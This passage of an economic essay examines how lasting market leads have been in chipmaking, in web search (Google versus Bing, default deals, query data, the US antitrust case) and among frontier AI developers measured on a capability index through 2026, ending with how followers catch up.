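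They then simulated two identical companies with and without this effect. With it, the companies took turns in the lead and were usually level or one step apart. Without it, they competed fiercely at first, but once one of them was seven steps behind, with a product less than a third as good as its rival's, it stopped trying. The leader then slowed down as well, and its lead became permanent. Being ahead was worth about $75 billion when the follower could learn from the leader, and more than $300 billion when it couldn't.

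Intel and AMD licensed much of each other's technology, which gave them an unusual reason to learn from each other. The simulation without catch-up might better describe companies that keep their methods secret.

Goettler and Gordon also found that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster if AMD had never existed. This seems to contradict Arrow, who expected a company without rivals to be slow to replace its own product. But processors last for years, so most buyers already had one, and Intel could sell them another only by making it clearly better. A disk drive maker that introduced a smaller drive lost sales of its larger one, while Intel had already collected the money for its old processors.

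The advantage of having no rival was small, however. In the model, Intel alone spends about twice as much on research as the two companies spent together, but progress is only 4.2% faster. The result reverses if enough people are buying their first processor, because Intel then has less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade. Goettler and Gordon never observed the industry with only one company, so the comparison relies on their model of how Intel would have behaved.

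### Which leads lasted

Samsung and TSMC stayed ahead because they kept winning enough orders in each new generation of chips to pay for the next factory and to practise on a large scale. Intel had the most experience in memory in 1974 and in advanced logic chips in 2012, when it was also very profitable, but it lost both leads, so experience and money do not explain which leads lasted.

Several leaders lost their lead when demand moved to a kind of customer they did not serve well. Japanese memory makers were strongest in mainframes when personal computers took over, and Intel had few customers in smartphones. Samsung's long lead in memory ended when AI created demand for a product that SK hynix was better at making. TSMC is less exposed to such changes because it makes chips for nearly everyone who designs them. When demand shifted from phones towards AI, TSMC's orders shifted from some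 of its customers to others. It also has no processor or phone business of its own, so it risks less cannibalisation than most leaders do when it introduces a new process.

The number of companies able to challenge a leader has fallen too. Thirty-two companies sold DRAM between 1974 and 1992, but three now make more than 90% of it. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced logic chips. A factory now costs $20 billion, so a newcomer can hardly enter the DRAM market as Samsung did in 1983.

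Intel had only two close challengers left by 2018, Samsung and TSMC, but TSMC still overtook it. TSMC's lead is also much younger than Intel's was when it ended, so it is too early to say that TSMC's position is more durable. Intel looked just as secure in 2012 as TSMC does now, and it lost its lead when one generation of its manufacturing process arrived three years late.

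## Leadership in web search

Leadership in web search changed quickly in the first decade and has hardly changed since. Yahoo and AltaVista were among the most popular search sites of the late 1990s, Google had passed them by about 2004, and it now has roughly 90% of the world market. Search has become the standard example of a self-reinforcing lead because a search engine collects data from everyone who uses it. This lead has lasted even though search engines are free and users can switch in a few keystrokes, which should make customers easy to lose.

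### From AltaVista to Google

Yahoo began in 1994 as a hand-compiled directory of websites. AltaVista, which the computer maker Digital Equipment launched in December 1995, searched the full text of millions of pages and soon had a very large audience. It competed with Lycos, Excite, HotBot and others, and no company dominated. *Monopoly Power on the Web*, a 2001 study, put the combined share of the four largest search engines at 58%, and market concentration at about the level that eight or nine equally large companies would produce.

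Microsoft's search engine lost to a newcomer that no browser favoured, even though Microsoft seemed to have the best position. Its Internet Explorer had an estimated 75% of the browser market. By default, the browser opened on Microsoft's own MSN site or on a page that linked to it, and more than 60% of people never changed that default.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. Existing search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, which website owners could manipulate. Google also used the links between pages. It divided each page's score equally among the pages it linked to, so a link from a high-scoring page with few other links was worth the most. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026), a critic of the company, credits Google's rise to a clean interface and excellent results. Because links are public, the method needed no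 record of past searches, so a company with hardly any users could produce better results than companies with millions.

Yahoo then helped Google, its future rival, by choosing it to supply Yahoo's search results in 2000. Yahoo bought AltaVista's owner in 2003 and switched to its own search technology in 2004, but by early 2005 Google handled a little over a third of American searches and Yahoo a little under a third. Google's share was 80% in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, according to figures a federal court later used. Microsoft's Bing, launched in 2009, was a distant second.

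Google's twenty years at the top don't by themselves show that being ahead helped, because a gap of more than 70 percentage points would take a very long time to close by chance. Its lead has at least five possible explanations. Google may simply have better technology. It may learn more from its users' searches than its rivals do from theirs. It may be able to spend more, because an index costs about the same to maintain however many people search it, and Omidyar Network (2020) put Google's at 500 to 600 billion pages. People may use Google out of habit, without knowing how good the alternatives are. Or Google may be keeping its users by paying to be the default search engine, which a browser or phone uses unless its owner changes the setting. *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* (Silverio, 2026) gives an estimate of $20 billion a year for its payments to Apple alone.

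### The query-data loop

Suppose someone searches for the error code of an old dishwasher, ignores the first two results and clicks the third. The search engine records the click. After enough people do the same, it moves the third result to the top, and the next person finds the answer sooner. If better results attract more users, the engine receives more searches and can improve more of its results.

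Common searches contribute little to this loop, because even a small search engine has handled them many times. Larger engines have an advantage in rare searches. If one search in ten million is for that error code, an engine with a billion searches a day receives it about 100 times a day, while an engine with ten million receives it about once a day.

*Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, measured the effect in the records of two large search engines. The click-through rate, or how often people clicked on a result, was much higher for popular searches, but these may also be easier to answer. The study therefore followed several thousand new queries at each engine as clicks on them accumulated. Click-through rates rose about two percentage points from around 70% over the first 1,000 clicks, and learning seemed to slow after that. About 98% of clicks went to pages the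 engine already knew, so the gain came mainly from ranking known pages better.

A difference of two percentage points could matter more than it seems to. He and colleagues note that if a newcomer could reach 60% without any data, two or three points would be 20 to 30% of the range in which search engines compete. Size also helps indirectly. He and colleagues linked queries that led people to the same pages and found that 1.1 billion rare queries expressed only about a tenth as many distinct intentions. More data made it possible to link more of these queries. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) adds that at Yahoo, knowing more about each user made learning across users more efficient, so studies that ignore this may underestimate the advantage of size.

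In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied 43,991 queries that were new to Bing. They estimate that each doubling of a query's past searches raises the top result's click-through rate by about half a percentage point. An engine that has seen a query ten times therefore gains roughly as much from ten more searches as one that has seen it 1,000 times gains from another 1,000. Learning by doing in chip factories follows the same pattern, which makes catching up easier than pulling ahead. With all of Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

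A much smaller search engine has more to gain from more user data. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Cliqz, a German company, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of user data, which removes the problem that popular queries are easier. People then rated the results without knowing their source. More data substantially improved the results for rare queries and did almost nothing for popular ones. Cliqz was about as good as Google on popular queries. On rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, Google's results were only slightly worse than on popular ones, while Cliqz's were much worse. Cliqz gave up its search engine that spring.

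Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment at a small Chinese search engine. When the engine stopped using the market leader's data for some users, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

The results for Bing and Cliqz are compatible because Cliqz had so little data that adding more made a large difference, whereas Bing has been collecting data for years. A lack of query data can therefore help explain why new search engines fail, but it is a poor explanation of why Bing is so far behind. But the estimate for Bing is less reliable than the Cliqz experiment, because it comes only from new queries and depends on strong assumptions about why click-through rates change.

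### Paying people to try Bing

The loop also requires people to switch to the search engine with better results. Allcott and colleagues tested whether they do, along with the effects of defaults and habit, in a field experiment in spring 2024. They recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop, then recorded their searches for two months through a browser extension. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom normally used Google.

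Researchers required some of the Google users in an experiment to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. Bing's share of these users' searches rose only from 0.7% to 1.9%, which suggests that the effort of changing a setting explains little of Google's lead.

Other Google users were offered money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they also had to choose a search engine. A payment of $1 gave Bing 31% of the group's searches, $10 gave it 64% and $25 gave it 74%, so many people hardly cared which engine they used while others strongly preferred Google. About a third of those who took the money and used Bing as agreed were still using it when the experiment ended. In a follow-up survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Both groups had to make the same choice, so the difference between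 them comes from having tried Bing.

The researchers offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days and did not make them choose again afterwards. Bing's share was 73% during those two days and 44% two weeks after the start. From the fourth week on it was about 40%, almost twice the 22% in the group that was offered money to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose. The 40% and 22% figures both include people who turned the offer down. The extra share came largely from people who would have preferred Google but didn't get round to switching back. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default.

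For some of the people who had accepted $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page so that the effect of quality could be measured. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, from about 24%, and people rated Bing lower. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as nine points. The ratings also suggest that Google users who had not yet tried Bing expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

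Allcott and colleagues then used these results to simulate the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing:

| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch without effort | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Both of the above | 75.8% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then everyone must choose | 74.1% |
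| Google shares its query data with Bing | 88.9% |

If people simply paid more attention to their choice of search engine, Google would gain slightly, because some people who prefer Google use Bing only because it is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points but leave many people with a search engine they like less, a loss that Allcott and colleagues value at $73 per person a year.

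The query-data loop is very weak between Google and Bing. Allcott and colleagues calculate that it adds only about 1% to any change in market share, so if Bing gained 100 users for some other reason, the extra data would bring it about one more. For a lead to compound through this loop alone, 100 new users would have to bring in at least another 100.

The experiment left out phones, where changing the default may be harder, and its participants were paid survey-takers. It also measured responses to a worse ranking over weeks, while a reputation for better results may take years to build. Google's current product reflects two decades of high revenue. The finding that 75.8% of users would choose it with full information shows that it is better or more familiar today, but not how much of its quality is due to Google having been ahead.

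### *United States v. Google*

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, arguing that its contracts to be the default search engine illegally shut out competitors. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results. He also found that Google had the best search engine. Both findings can be true, because a company can win customers with a better product and then use its profits to make it harder for rivals to win them back.

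Google spent about $26 billion a year on default placement, and roughly half of American searches went through the browsers and devices its contracts covered. According to the court record, Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80% of its searches on iPhones and other mobile Apple devices if Apple made another search engine the default. Google's internal tests also indicated that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue, which fits the weak response Allcott and colleagues found.

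Judge Mehta considered query data more important than the experiment's results suggest. He noted that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years, and he concluded that the contracts had kept rivals from reaching the scale they needed. However, if each doubling of data improves quality by the same small amount, even a very large difference in volume produces a modest difference in quality.

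His remedies ruling of September 2025 ordered Google to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors. It banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, and it rejected the government's request that Google sell the Chrome browser. One reason for this restraint was that AI companies had become serious competitors since the case began. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs in support of the government, complains that the court left Google the tools it uses against competitors. Allcott and colleagues estimate that sharing data would not noticeably help Bing, but that Google would lose a great deal without its default positions. The Cliqz experiment suggests that shared data would be more useful to a small search engine.

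Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states that had joined the case asked for a ban on paying for defaults. Google replied in October that it had won by competing on the merits, and that doing so is never illegal. The law on Google's defaults is still unsettled, and the two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

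### How far chatbots have cut into Google's lead

Microsoft had a chance to use AI to overtake Google in search when it added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to Bing in February 2023, before Google had anything similar in its own search engine. But the chatbot could do little to attract people who never opened Bing, and *Market or Markets?* (2024) found no sign of the shift to Bing that some people had predicted. It found that 79.3% of its participants preferred Google and that this was stable over time.

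ChatGPT did better as a separate product. In November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's volume, after growing by 20% in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). If that growth continued and Google's volume stayed the same, ChatGPT would match Google in about a year and a half, but two months of growth reported by OpenAI itself is a poor basis for a forecast.

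OpenAI's count of ChatGPT searches is uncertain. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI includes every question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that web traffic data show a different result. OpenAI's count leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers without searching, even though some of them would once have been Google searches. It may also include several follow-up questions where one Google search would have been enough.

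Southern's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (2026) cites an estimate by the traffic-analysis company Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, although other research finds that people search less often. Google's own figures show no decline. Its revenue from search and related services rose by 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Silverio concludes that AI has enlarged the search market but reduced Google's share of it, which would explain how searches on Google and on competing services could both be rising.

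Google is also merging AI Mode, which answers in conversation, and the AI summaries above ordinary results with traditional search, as Haynes (2026) describes in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* that growth in search revenue slowed for a second quarter in a row, partly because AI Mode earns less from advertising. Disk drive makers faced the same choice between protecting an old product and replacing it themselves, and many waited too long. Google has let AI Mode draw users away from traditional search, probably because it would otherwise lose them to ChatGPT.

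Google's lead in web search has not reversed. Even by OpenAI's count, Google handles five times as many searches as ChatGPT, and no other conventional search engine is close. But the product is changing, and Google's lead in the wider market for answering questions has eroded since 2022. ChatGPT gained ground by offering something visibly different, as Google had done around 2000.

### Why Google stayed ahead

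The evidence suggests that Google took the lead because its technology was better. It had few users, little query data and no default placement when it began to overtake companies that had these advantages. If three quarters of desktop users would choose Google over Bing when fully informed, quality still accounts for most of its share.

Much of the rest comes from people not knowing how good the alternative is, and default placement keeps them from finding out. Defaults are powerful when two products are so close that many people would switch for a dollar, but they did not keep people on Microsoft's search engine when Google was plainly better. Query data make it harder for a small company to enter the market, but they give Google only a slight advantage over a large rival such as Bing.

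Google's greater spending may be the most important feedback, but nobody has measured its effect nearly as well. The number of users largely determines Google's profits, which pay for engineers, the search index and deals to be the default search engine. A rival with equally good results would still have to persuade people to try them, and Google can spend $26 billion a year on default deals to make that less likely.

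## How often the lead has changed among AI developers since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top score between then and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

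The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times" and concludes that competition has become much fiercer. But a new top model can come from the company that already led, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in October 2025.

### Counting companies instead of models

The table uses the scores Epoch AI published with its analysis, which run to mid-June 2026. The last column shows the new leader's margin over the old one on the day the lead changed.

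| Company with the top score | From | Days | Top models | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 | – |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus | 1.04 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 0.71 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.22 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 | 6.56 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 |
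| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 2.18 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.95 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 187 so far | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.29 |

The lead passed from one company to another eight times. The other eight changes were all OpenAI replacing its own model. (That makes 16 new top models rather than 17. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, which may explain the difference.)

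Between the end of GPT-4's run and mid-June 2026, OpenAI had the top score on 80% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%. From September 2024 onwards, OpenAI was out of first place for only 45 days. Its last three periods in the lead each lasted more than six months, much longer than if the lead had changed every seven weeks.

### Changes too small to mean much

In seven of the eight changes, the new leader was ahead by less than three points, and in all eight its uncertainty range overlaps the old leader's. The largest margin was o1-mini's, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than six points, but even there the bottom of o1-mini's range is below the top of Claude's.

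A change of leader can mean little, as happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. That month the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160, and that Anthropic was ahead for the first time in over a year. A few weeks later, Epoch AI's scores put GPT-5.5 Pro back on top, at 161.29 against 161.00. The ranges are 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5, so on this evidence the two models were level.

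Google's time in the lead also depends on the version of the index. In the scores behind Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which end in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro is still two points above GPT-5.2, so Google's second lead didn't end after 23 days. The scores behind a later Epoch AI analysis of open-weight models put Gemini 3.1 Pro first for two weeks in February and March 2026, when the table above shows no lead for Google.

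The count also leaves out models that the public couldn't use, such as Claude Mythos Preview. If scaling01's estimate of its score is right, Anthropic was ahead for the 16 days in April 2026 before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and the total rises from eight changes to ten.

One way to filter out noise is to count a lead change only when a company beats the current leader's best model by a minimum margin. With a minimum of two points, the lead changes four times: to Google in March 2025, back to OpenAI in April, to Google again in November, and back to OpenAI in February 2026. With a minimum of three points, OpenAI keeps the lead from March 2023 to June 2026.

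Three points is about two and a half months of progress, so the stricter rule would miss some real changes, such as two companies taking turns being two months ahead. But the result falls from eight to zero with this small adjustment, so it is weak evidence of who was really ahead. It does show that no rival opened a large public lead over OpenAI in those three years.

### The second half of 2026

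OpenAI's long hold on first place weakened after June. Its GPT-6 Astra had the top score in early autumn, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched it in October. Anthropic then led alone for eight days in November, between the releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two companies have been roughly tied since.

That brings the number of changes between companies to at least nine since February 2024. There may have been more over the summer, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were close to or slightly ahead of OpenAI's best models. Fable 5.2's five-point lead counts even under the three-point rule. Under that rule, Anthropic still leads in December because OpenAI has only drawn level.

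Artificial Analysis's index is more favourable to Anthropic than Epoch AI's scores, which put it almost level with OpenAI in June and again in November. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the index when it came out, one point behind the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2.

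The lead in coding also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out, Fable 5.1 led that index with 70 points. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 67, about the same as Fable 5.

### Comparison with luck

OpenAI's 80% share of the days is not strong evidence of a lasting advantage, because a random walk often produces a share that large. If two equally good rivals start level and the gap between them moves only by chance, there is a 59% probability that one of them will lead at least 80% of the time. A third rival lowers that probability, but not enough to make OpenAI's record remarkable.

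The size of the gap between developers is more informative than their order. The next table shows OpenAI's best score minus Anthropic's at the end of each quarter, except for the last figure, which is from mid-June 2026.

| | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 2026 | 2.4 | 0.3 | | |

The gap typically moved by about four points a quarter, slightly more than the three points assumed in the earlier examples. In a random walk with moves of that size, the gap would typically end up about 12 points from where it started after nine quarters. The actual gap ended up 1.3 points from where it started, and a random walk would finish that close less than one time in ten.

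This hints that something tends to close the gap between the two companies, but ten observations are very few. Release dates also exaggerate the quarterly changes. OpenAI's 8.4-point lead in December 2024 came just after it released o1, and most of it disappeared two months later when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the companies' internal models were closer than their public ones, the real gap changed less each quarter, and its return to almost zero is less surprising.

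The figures are harder to reconcile with a lead that compounds. At the end of 2024, OpenAI was more than eight points ahead of Anthropic, equal to about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Eighteen months later, that lead had almost disappeared. Evidence from one pair of companies can't rule out compounding, particularly if AI's contribution to research became important only in 2026.

### The companies behind the leader

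Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever had the top score, but companies' positions within and around that group have changed a great deal. The next table shows how many points each company's best public model was behind the top score.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 4.9 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Google | 9.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
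| xAI | no score | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Meta | 12.6 | 13.8 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral | 8.0 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 26.0 |
| Best Chinese model | 9.0 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Anthropic was in a weak position as recently as the summer of 2025. From late July to late September, its best model scored slightly lower than an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The difference was well within the margin of error, but few people looking at those scores would have predicted that Anthropic would be level with OpenAI a year later.

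Google led in late 2025 but fell behind in early 2026. By June it was six points behind the leader, and its best score was within two points of Meta's, xAI's and Alibaba's. For a while, two companies were at the frontier and these four were some months behind. Google narrowed the gap to three points in October with Gemini 4 Argon.

Elon Musk's xAI came closest to joining the three. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was less than a point behind OpenAI's o3-pro and ahead of everything from Google and Anthropic, so xAI was in second place until Gemini 3 Pro came out that November. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. xAI came within two points of the top again in February 2026 with Grok 4.20, but its next scored model, Grok 4.3 Beta, did worse while the top score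 rose.

Meta fell much further behind and then recovered. Its Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was one point behind the best model. Llama 4 was 12 points behind when it came out in April 2025, and by the end of that year Meta's deficit was nearly 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which was within 3.4 points of the top. Meta's score had risen by more than 21 points in a year, while the top score rose by about 13. A company with enough money and staff can evidently get close again after falling far behind, although Meta has not yet reached first place.

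The French company Mistral has not made a similar recovery. In July 2024, its Mistral Large 2 was 2.5 points behind the top model. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 was almost 12 points behind, and Epoch AI had not scored a better Mistral model by June 2026. Part of the 26-point gap may therefore reflect missing tests rather than slow progress, but Mistral was already well behind when it was last tested.

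Mistral and Meta were almost equally far from the frontier in the summer of 2024 but not two years later, so the earlier distance was a poor guide to the later one. The best Chinese score, by contrast, has stayed eight to ten points behind at every date in the table. The company with that score changed from 01.AI to DeepSeek and then to Alibaba, so the steady gap doesn't show how much the Chinese companies' positions changed relative to each other.

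### How long rivals take to match a model

The time a rival takes to catch up can change even when the gap in points stays constant. The next table therefore shows, for several of OpenAI's top models, how many months passed before each rival released a model that scored at least as high. The figures use the same Epoch AI scores, except for the July 2026 Chinese match, which uses scaling01's preliminary score for Moonshot's Kimi-K3.

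| OpenAI model | Released | Anthropic | Google | First Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 3 | over 3 | over 4 |

Other developers took much longer to match GPT-4 than to match any later model. But GPT-4's score is one of the least certain, with a range 12 points wide, so the first row is only a rough guide.

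Since then, Anthropic's delay has fallen from between five and seven months to two or three. The Chinese companies' delay hasn't fallen. They took seven months to match o1 and seven to match GPT-5.2 Pro, with slightly longer delays in between.

An error of a point or two in a score can change these delays by months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in November 2025, just short of GPT-5's 150. Counting that as a match would cut Anthropic's delay for GPT-5 from six months to under four. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of o3 almost two months before a Chinese model passed o3. The fall in Anthropic's delay is more convincing than any single delay because it shows up in several models.

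Epoch AI similarly estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model that reached the frontier in those years came from the United States.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was only three points behind OpenAI's o1, released the month before, an unusually small gap that many people took as a sign that China had almost caught up. Alibaba came about as close that July. Both times the gap widened again because the American companies released several better models before the next big Chinese improvement. Someone who had measured the gap only in those two months would have wrongly concluded that the Chinese delay was disappearing.

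Open-weight models are a slightly different group from Chinese models, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models on average, compared with three months in its estimate for 2025. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This is consistent with the suspicion that some developers of open models train them to do well on public benchmarks.

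Epoch AI also puts the 2026 gap at eight points, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of four months. At 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months. The frontier was rising faster than that in early 2026, which explains some of the difference, but individual releases also suggest a longer lag. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June, five and seven months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed both scores. Four months is probably the low end of the range.

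None of these measurements shows followers steadily catching up with the frontier. The delay for Chinese and open-weight models has been roughly constant since 2024 or has grown slightly, so in that sense the American lead has persisted. Among the Western companies, Anthropic closed its gap with OpenAI and Meta closed most of a very large one, while xAI and Mistral failed to keep up.

### The lead in revenue

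Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

Most of that growth came within a few months. Revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, which implies just under $5 billion in the first quarter and just under $12 billion in the second. OpenAI still had the top score on Epoch AI's index among publicly available models for most of the second quarter, so Anthropic's customers were evidently not choosing by overall score. Many of them may have cared more about software engineering, where Anthropic has been strong, than about mathematics.

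This reversal is much clearer than any of the changes on the index, because revenue doesn't have the index's uncertainty range of several months. It was also unusually fast for business. Google took several years to overtake Yahoo in search, and TSMC took about six to go from three years behind Intel to ahead of it.

If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year. But that rate is a third of the previous quarter's, and other companies' records give little reason to expect unusually fast growth to last. Anthropic also went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed expensive short-term compute contracts, which suggests that demand had grown faster than the computing power it had arranged in advance.

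## How followers catch up

A lead grows over time only if followers' copying doesn't offset it. A follower can read the leader's published research, learn from its products what is possible, hire its staff, or train on the outputs of its models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assesses each channel by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, since otherwise it doesn't narrow the gap.

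The essay is about developers with far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both adopt a method that halves the compute needed for a given result. Each can now do twice as much, so the leader's advantage is still tenfold. If only the follower has a shortcut that cuts its compute needs by three quarters, the leader's advantage falls to 2.5-fold.

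### Published research

In reinforcement learning, a developer needs to know whether an answer was better than the model's usual attempts. A common older method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate this. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, instead has the model answer each question several times and favours the answers that score above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formulas, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use GRPO as easily as a small company can.

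Published research helps both leaders and followers, and it may help leaders more. Epoch AI points out that some methods, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Leaders can also run more experiments to test which published ideas work.

Companies don't publish everything, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains stays with the developer that made them, so knowledge may spread more slowly than people often assume. It also finds that better methods matter most below the frontier, where they fit existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models. Advances at the frontier come mainly from more compute, which a follower can't get from published research.

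In Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, published research is the wind that pushes both. It shortens the time between them without changing their order.

### Learning that something is possible

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about how it trained the model, but its rivals now knew that the approach worked and was worth a large share of their compute. Within months, several had their own reasoning models.

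DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows that followers needed little information about the leader's methods. For a first version, DeepSeek gave an existing model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without showing it any examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

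R1 may still have learned something from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had written. It therefore repeated the experiment on a small model released in August 2024, before o1. That model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version trained in the ordinary way, so the method works without any of o1's reasoning to imitate.

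Some companies were probably working on reasoning before o1 appeared, which would make copying look faster than it was. The academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is clearer evidence of how quickly followers can copy. A small team knew roughly how the system was organised but not its exact design or training methods. Within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, which used roughly half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team published on the same day as DeepMind's full paper, so it couldn't have worked from that paper.

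This channel passes Epoch AI's test because the leader already knows that its own method works. But the follower still has to find out how to make it work and then train a model. Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes three months. If so, even a company that understood everything on launch day would be three months behind, and a leader improving by 14 points a year would have gained another 3.5 points by then. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others hasn't spared them the need to experiment.

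### Researchers who change employers

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of failed experiments, which papers and product launches reveal little about. This knowledge can save their new colleagues months of work, even if the researchers take no documents with them.

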